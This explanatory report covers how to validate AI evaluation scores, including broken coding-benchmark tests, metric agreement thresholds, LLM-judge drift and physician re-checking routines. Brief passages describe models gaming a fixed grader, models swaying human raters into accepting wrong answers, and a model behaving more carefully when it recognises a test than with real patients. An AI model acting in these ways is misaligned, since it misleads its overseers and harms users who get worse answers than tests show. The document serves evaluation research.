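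OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken too. Some of the tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete work passes. The second problem was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of all tasks. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points came from passing broken tasks. The number of broken tasks therefore doesn't tell us whether to move a score up or down, so someone has to look at which patches passed and which failed.

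### What a gain of one point means

Translation researchers often have to decide whether a small improvement in a metric matters. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) answered this in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* by working out how often people agree with a metric about which of two systems is better, depending on the difference between the systems' scores.

They used 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had already rated. For each pair, they calculated the difference in the metric's scores and checked whether the human ratings favoured the same system. They then sorted the pairs by the size of the difference. To find out what a gain of 1 BLEU point means, for instance, they took the 300 pairs with differences closest to 1 and counted how often people agreed with BLEU. Finally, they fitted a smooth curve to the results:

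agreement = φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂ × difference))

Here φ₁ is the highest agreement that the metric ever reaches, and φ₂ is how quickly it gets there. These are the differences needed for several levels of agreement, where 50% is no better than tossing a coin:

| Agreement with people | BLEU | ChrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
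| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 |

A one-point gain means about 64% agreement on BLEU, 70% on ChrF (which compares short strings of characters) and more than 90% on COMET-22. These figures differ partly because the metrics use different scales, just as a degree Celsius is larger than a degree Fahrenheit. But converting between scales would not make BLEU as good as COMET-22, because BLEU gets the order wrong more than a tenth of the time even when the difference is large.

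The same gain on the same metric can also mean different things depending on which systems are compared. People agreed with a 2-point BLEU gain about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. The average over all pairs, about 77%, describes neither case. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU to compare unrelated systems.

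With a large enough set of test sentences, a gain of 0.1 on COMET-22 can be highly statistically significant, even though people would agree that the higher-scoring system is better only about 55% of the time.

The thresholds are approximate. The fitted curve puts 80% agreement at 2.34 BLEU points, while the unsmoothed data reach it only at about 3.5. Human ratings of two similar systems are noisy, so some of the disagreement comes from the ratings rather than the metric. Hardly any of the systems were based on LLMs, so the thresholds may not hold for current translation systems. The table applies only to rankings, so a buyer can't use it to judge how good a translation is or how much better one system is than another.

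A company can do the same with its own records. Suppose it has run 40 A/B tests and kept the LLM judge's scores for both versions. It can take the 20 tests with the largest score differences and count how often users preferred the version the judge scored higher. If they did in 16 of the 20, the agreement is 80%, with an interval from about 58% to 92%. That is much less precise than a result from 300 pairs, but it comes from the company's own product and users.

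### Writing the result down

An evaluator can state in one sentence what a score was tied to and for which cases:

> For [the population of cases and systems], [the automated metric] was [the score], which is [the difference, with its interval] [higher or lower] than the score [the raters] would have given according to [the reference], after [the correction].

The interval should cover the uncertainty in the correction as well as in the scores, as one from prediction-powered inference does. For METR's study, that means using the wider interval that allows for the small number of human patches:

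Five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025 each attempted 95 issues from three open-source Python projects once. On average, about 58% of their patches passed the automated tests. Four of the projects' maintainers also judged whether they would have merged the patches. Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that had previously been merged, the merge rate for the AI patches was divided by 68%. The test pass rate was 24 percentage points (95% interval roughly 16 to 33) higher than this adjusted merge rate.

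## Keeping the link valid as models, users and experts change

A measured link between a score and human judgement holds for particular models, users and standards, and all of these change. A clinic whose chatbot gets a new underlying model twice a year can't assume that last year's comparison with physicians still applies.

### Better models make more convincing mistakes

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether an unchanged judge keeps making the same errors as the models it grades improve. The study used 35 versions of one coding agent, most with different underlying models, that had all attempted the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Three LLM judges read each patch without seeing the test results and decided whether it fixed the issue.

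The judges were far more likely to accept a failed patch when a stronger agent had written it. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. On the same issues, the judges' false acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of a different agent, OpenHands.

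Errors like these can make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. When a developer changed the settings of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues it solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but two of the judges reported significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Reusing an old correction can make the error larger. Li took 20 pairs of successive versions and corrected each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old one, which raised the average error in the measured difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Fiedler had found a similar problem when two models shared one correction.

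This study used the benchmark's own tests as the reference, and those tests sometimes reject good patches. If they rejected good patches from strong agents more often, some of the judges' apparent mistakes would be errors in the tests. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. It disputed the test result for 23% of them, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. No engineer has checked these patches yet.

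Human labels provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Li also analysed 1,106 attempts at web tasks by four agents, which experts had marked as successes or failures. All 15 automated evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 points on average. They accepted the weakest agent's failures less often, by 6.7 points. With only four agents, chance could explain the order.

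LLM judges fine-tuned for grading also become outdated. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to hard mathematics problems. Judges trained on weaker, mostly older models' answers were always less accurate on answers from stronger models. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points, and these judges still graded the weaker models' answers about as well.

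### Training towards the metric

Developers can break the link themselves by training a model to score well. Li cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained models against a fixed automated grader and found that the grader's score kept rising after true quality had begun to fall. Li also cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers, so human labels are vulnerable too. OpenAI may have had this problem with GPT-4o, which it trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

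If a score rises while fresh human labels stay flat, the link between them may be weakening. A team can reduce this risk by using different judges for training and evaluation, and by keeping some test questions private. Public questions become less useful over time. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

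Another remedy is to use new questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Because the model might have learned about old vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also built a version of the test using vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026.

A model that recognises tests can do better on them than in use, even if the questions weren't in its training data. It may answer more carefully when a message looks like an exam case, and physicians who label its test answers will then be grading more careful answers than patients get. Perfect agreement between the judge and the physicians wouldn't reveal this, because both grade the same test answers.

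The clinic can check for a gap between test and real performance by having physicians label real conversations as well as test cases. Suppose they accept 85% of the old model's test answers and 95% of the new model's, but 80% of each model's answers in real conversations. The gain on the test hasn't carried over to patients, possibly because the new model recognises tests.

### New questions, new standards and new judges

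A judge's overall error can grow when users start asking different questions, even if neither the judge nor the chatbot changes. Suppose the judge's score is 2 points too high for questions about symptoms and 20 points too high for requests to explain blood tests. If 5% of conversations are about blood tests and the rest are about symptoms, the overall score is 2.9 points too high. If patients discover that the chatbot can read blood tests and the share rises to 40%, the overall score is 9.2 points too high.

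The team can detect this by comparing the topics of recent conversations with those in its labelled sample. It should then label more conversations on the topics that have become more common. Weidinger and colleagues recommend building tests from real conversations after release, as WildBench does.

Standards change, for example when a new guideline lowers the threshold for treating high blood pressure or when a team's criteria drift as it sees more answers. Outdated advice then scores well against the old labels. To detect this, physicians can relabel some old answers without seeing the earlier labels.

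The judge may change too, sometimes without notice, when its provider updates the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled answers. The answers and labels stay the same, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. But the set contains no answers from the new chatbot, so it can't reveal the kind of error that Li found.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a fixed set of answers to decide what to do with a replacement judge. If the new judge is only harsher or more lenient, the team can adjust its scores. If it ranks the answers differently, the team has to re-score its old results. If it can't separate good answers from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends adjusting a judge's scores by matching their average and spread to those of the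 human scores.

A new judge may also apply a rule that the old reference did not check. In Li's tests on customer-service agents for a shop, GPT-4o's task completion rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, based on the final state of the shop's database. GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. Across these tests and a similar set for an airline, it rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations. In about a third of these, it cited a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke that rule in every conversation. The shop would have to decide whether the rule matters before it could say which score was right.

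### A re-checking routine

A team can check for all of these changes each time it gets a new model:

1. Draw a random sample of the new model's answers to current users' questions, and mix in some old answers that already have labels.
2. Have physicians label all of them without knowing which model wrote each one, and run the judge on them.
3. Make the three comparisons below.
4. Correct the new model's score using labels for its own answers.
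5. Rebuild the judge if its errors exceed a limit set in advance.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Judge's scores for the old answers, then and now | The judge has changed |
| Physicians' labels for the old answers, then and now | Standards have changed, or these physicians are stricter or more lenient |
| Judge's errors on the old model's answers and on the new model's | The new model or its users' questions bring out different errors |

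Suppose physicians labelled 200 random answers from last year's model and now label 200 from its successor. The physicians' labels and the judge's scores for the old answers haven't changed.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians accept | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| Judge accepts | 145 (72.5%) | 181 (90.5%) |
| Agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Good answers the judge rejects | 7 of 140 (5%) | 4 of 170 (2%) |
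| Bad answers the judge accepts | 12 of 60 (20%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Agreement is the same only because the new model gives fewer bad answers for the judge to get wrong. The judge now accepts half of the bad answers instead of a fifth, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.003). If the team applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with last year's error rates, it would get (0.905 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 94%, which is further from the physicians' 85% than the uncorrected 90.5%.

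Whether to rebuild the judge depends on what it is for. Suppose the clinic uses the judge to block bad answers and has decided to rebuild it if it lets through more than 30% of them. The 95% interval for the new rate of missed bad answers is 33% to 67%, entirely above the limit, so the clinic should rebuild the judge. If the interval had included 30%, the clinic would have needed more labels to decide.

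The clinic can keep the judge if it uses it only to estimate the chatbot's average quality. The judge's squared correlation with physicians, ρ², has fallen from 0.59 to 0.34, so with unlimited judge scores, the 200 labels now give an estimate as precise as about 300 labels would alone, down from about 490. That is still a useful gain, and prediction-powered inference with the new labels removes the judge's bias from the estimate.

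Rebuilding means tuning the judge on some of the new answers and testing it on others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends setting the thresholds beforehand and re-checking the judge whenever its provider updates it.

Smaller samples cost less but can detect only large changes. In Li's simulations, checking 80 coding tasks for two versions of an agent measured the difference between the versions to within about 7.5 points, and adding the judge's scores narrowed that margin by only 5%.

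### When the model outperforms the experts

The routine relies on physicians being able to recognise a bad answer, but in some fields models now do better than the people who might check them. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes a comparison that his employer, Mercor, published in October. Twelve licensed junior accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, each did four month-end tasks that required finding the right figures in a company's files, doing the calculations and producing a table.

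The accountants averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

Mercor sells expert labour to AI developers, so it benefits if they conclude that good tests now need teams of experts. Barton acknowledges the study's limits. The original tasks were designed for AI models to fail, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. The people who wrote them had expected junior accountants to score only about 30%. The participants had no colleagues to ask, and the tasks left out work such as talking to clients.

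The study shows that one junior accountant working alone would be a poor source of correct answers for these tasks. It doesn't show that people can no longer evaluate the models, since the 100% comes from criteria that people wrote. Checking a table against a finished answer key is much easier than producing the table. Evaluation is harder when a task has no key, because the expert has to find the right answer to know whether the model did.

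### Are human labels still a gold standard?

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that human labels are no longer a reliable standard because people disagree, miss subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. They propose testing LLM judges for consistency instead, which requires no labels. A judge should give the same verdict when two answers swap places, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it should rank A above C.

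They also asked 20 graduate students to compare answers. When the answers were of similar quality, the students' verdicts for the two orders conflicted in 33.2% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for the most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But different students saw the two orders, so the 33.2% measures disagreement between people, while the 25.0% measures how often one model contradicts itself. Even so, ten of the 13 models had a higher conflict rate than the students.

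A judge can also be consistent but wrong. For example, one that always preferred the shorter answer would pass both consistency tests. Feng and colleagues show that the more consistent models make fewer errors on two existing benchmarks, so the tests can help a team choose between judges, but they needed those benchmarks' reference labels to show this.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three LLM judges agreed with each other on the comprehensiveness of legal answers much more than three people did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale). Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. These low correlations are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem, because if people agree at only 0.09, the average of three is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5.

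The argument against human labels is strongest for questions of fact, such as whether a sum is right or a drug interaction is dangerous. It doesn't apply to whether a patient prefers an answer, understands it or acts on it. In those cases the evaluator wants to measure the patient's response, which a model can only predict. The chatbots in the Oxford trial could answer medical questions far better than the participants, but the researchers needed the participants' responses to find out that they hadn't taken in the advice.

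### Alternatives to a single expert's label

For questions of fact, a team can consult several experts and give them more time. If three physicians are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But a panel won't correct errors that come from an outdated rule all its members learned. Careful review can also find errors that earlier checks missed, as when engineers auditing SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI found serious flaws in problems that people had already screened. Panels of LLMs have so far helped less. In Feng and colleagues' tests, combining three strong models reduced inconsistency on difficult pairs only from 25.0% to 24.5%.

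Experts can also use AI when labelling answers. In the 2026 trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, AI helped physicians whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. This suggests physicians can label an answer first, then read an AI's objections and revise the label, with little loss of accuracy. The team should keep both the original and revised labels. If physicians simply adopt the AI's view, comparing a judge with their final labels measures agreement between two models. The assisting model should therefore come from a different developer than the judge and the chatbot.

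AI can also flag labels to re-examine. In Li's study, GPT-5.5 disputed only 3% of the test results that the judges had unanimously agreed with. When most judges had disagreed with the tests, it disputed 23% of the failures and 49% of the passes. GPT-5.5 may share some of the judges' errors, so an engineer would have to settle these disputes.

Later outcomes can reveal errors by both experts and models. A scan can show whether the woman with the sore calf had a clot, whatever a physician thought of the chatbot's answer. Weidinger and colleagues cite US incident reports which revealed that some medical devices failed more often for some racial groups. The findings informed guidelines on whom to include in trials before release.

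Outcome records have gaps, however. If the chatbot tells people they have a pulled muscle and should rest, few of them will get a scan, so any clots it missed may never appear in the clinic's data. Following up a random sample of users, including those it told to rest, would reduce this bias.

### What benchmarks can still do

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He explains why in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

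Hardt argues that benchmarks are mainly good for ranking models. In image recognition, models' accuracy changed from one dataset to another, but their ranking mostly stayed the same, even on ImageNot, which researchers made as different as possible from the standard dataset, ImageNet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* similarly distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to find the better model, and as a certificate of how good a model is. It adds that the ranking needs evidence too, because a wrong ranking can send a whole field in the wrong direction.

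Hardt doesn't think the stable rankings of the ImageNet era carry over to language models. A weaker model may outscore a stronger one because it trained on more material resembling the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the leaders. As models overtake their human evaluators, LLM judges offer limited help, because a judge no more reliable than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

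His remedy for cramming is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. This compares the underlying models more fairly, but a clinic that buys a finished chatbot won't be using the version that had the extra training. The clinic still needs physicians' labels for the version its patients will use.
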